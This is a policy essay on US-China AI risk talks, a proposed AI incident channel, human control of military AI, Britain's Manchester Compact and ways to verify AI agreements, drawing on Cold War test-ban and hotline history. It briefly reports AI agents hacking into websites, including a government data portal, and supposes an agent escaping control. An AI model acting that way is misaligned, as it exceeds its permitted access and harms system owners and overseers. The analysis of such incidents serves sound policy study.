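China and the United States have had a maritime consultation agreement since 1998. It did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001, and in the first hours after the collision Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls. China suspended the talks in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. The talks have since resumed. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how well both sides were following their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

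Progress on a new memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A government can easily withhold such measures when it is angry, which may be when they are most needed.

### Studying a test ban before there was one

Public alarm about nuclear tests grew after an American explosion in 1954 spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. President Dwight Eisenhower did not know whether anyone could detect cheating, so he proposed that scientists from both sides study the question first.

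The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists considered how to detect nuclear explosions from sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and ground tremors. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land, plus some on ships, could detect and identify most explosions down to about five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year and negotiate a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

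But the experts had based their conclusions about underground tests largely on a single American explosion. New tests in October 1958 produced weaker tremors than expected, so an inspector could mistake many more earthquakes for bombs. When American negotiators presented the new figures in January 1959, Soviet negotiators suspected them of looking for a way out. Later that year American scientists argued that a country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A 1966 test in a Mississippi salt dome showed that this worked, though less well than they had calculated.

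The conference therefore did some harm by promising more than the evidence supported. Agreeing from the start on how to revise the findings would have been safer. By early 1963 the two sides were still arguing over how many inspections each would allow on its territory, with the Americans asking for seven a year and the Soviets offering three. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, but did not ban underground tests.

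Research continued anyway, and in the 1960s the United States paid for about 120 standardized seismic stations around the world. Geologists used their data to help establish the theory of plate tectonics. Governments agreed on a complete nuclear test ban in 1996, although it has not come into force. Its monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. The research was worth doing even though the treaty it was meant for came nearly four decades late.

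Technical talks cannot resolve a disagreement between governments over what the talks should cover, as a second conference in Geneva showed in November and December 1958. Experts met there to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegates wanted to study ways of watching missiles and aircraft, while the Soviet delegates wanted to discuss cutting troops and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They went home without an agreement. On nuclear tests, by contrast, both governments had asked their scientists the same question.

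### The AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 (Pakistan Today, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, 2024). They talked again in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, which China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under that mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

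Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. It is also unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

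Recent incidents could help define its purpose. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. A second kind of incident begins inside one government. Lonergan describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly led to war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. Officials would then need to ask the other side a question rather than report a fault of their own.

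Those two cases might need different people on the line, because an AI company would know what its agent had done, while a military command would know whether its forces were moving. Running the dialogue through trade officials gives it senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt it.

The two governments set the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests they discuss a similar topic, what developers must do before releasing a system. Either topic would give the experts a narrower question than the "risks and benefits" of AI.

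### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on keeping people involved in military decisions. It is unclear from his words, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which decisions the agreement covers. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

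Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

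Even a rule requiring an officer to approve each strike could mean little. An officer who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Each government could write such scenarios without waiting for the other or conceding anything.

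In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to reject a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, since few leaders want one. AI that gathers intelligence or recommends a course of action is harder to deal with, because a person may approve the final order after relying on the AI's incorrect output at every earlier step.

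### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement on AI when it leads the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

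Burnham was openly acting before the evidence was complete. He quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

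The compact would come late if that fear is right. Britain wants leaders to sign it at a summit in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act. The compact's form is undecided, and it will need American and Chinese support, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). By 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be.

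Incident reports and independent checks may be the most useful measures, since they would help governments even if the feared loss of control never happened. Britain can start on some of this without a treaty, and its institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

### Learning to check an AI agreement

Nobody can yet verify most promises about AI. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods can't yet prove to everyone's satisfaction that a model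 is safe.

Some promises would be easier to check than others. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on training large models. AI chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare fingerprints from a random sample of chips with the developer's records. If a secret project used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. They would not need to visit every data centre, and a fingerprint alone would not reveal the model.

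The method works only for chips inspectors know about, so smuggling would weaken it. Both sides would also have to trust the software that stores the fingerprints. It also would not show what an army does with a finished model. But engineers could test the method now in data centres at home or in friendly countries, which would help keep a future treaty possible. If it failed, governments would find out before relying on it.

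Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control, and favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. They point out that AI changes quickly while negotiations are slow, and that private companies, not governments, lead its development. Perry World House thinks people overstate these obstacles. It argues that the pace that matters for reducing risk is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command, where changes take a long time, than for hacking tools that work as soon as someone downloads them.

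### How these steps could do harm

An honest report of an incident also describes a weakness. If the United States told China exactly how one of its AI agents had escaped control, Chinese hackers might be able to use the same flaw. Inspections cause a similar problem, and in both cases states can limit the detail they share. A message could say that the break-in was accidental and that the company had shut the agent down, without explaining how it happened. Exchanging test methods needs more care, because a good test of dangerous abilities also helps a developer measure progress towards them. Trump has already set limits on sharing, saying in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

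Governments can also lie through these channels. In 1962 Soviet leaders used a trusted private contact to assure Kennedy that they were not putting offensive missiles in Cuba. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev, whose troops had just killed the Afghan leader, replied that the Afghan government had invited them in.

A communication channel between governments can be useful even if some messages are false. Suppose an AI system traced to China breaks into an American power company, and Washington at first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would explain 80 per cent of accidents and send a false explanation after 40 per cent of attacks. The chance that Beijing ordered the break-in then falls to about 18 per cent if an explanation arrives, and rises to about 56 per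 cent if none does.

So silence becomes more alarming once a channel exists, because Washington expects to hear something. If the channel is silent because nobody was on duty, it has made the crisis worse. The operators of the 1963 hotline sent each other test messages every hour, partly to prevent this. An AI channel with no agreed staff and no definition of an incident would carry the same risk.

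The last objection is that talking can replace restraint. Lonergan warns that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself. The hotline did not slow the arms race, since the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew about tenfold between 1963 and 1986. But it probably did not displace a deeper agreement, because the superpowers were already deadlocked over inspections when they set it up. The partial test ban is more worrying, because it ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

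Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the AI channel has not yet replaced any restraint he was willing to accept. That could change if public fear of AI keeps growing and officials start citing the dialogue as a reason that no limits are needed.
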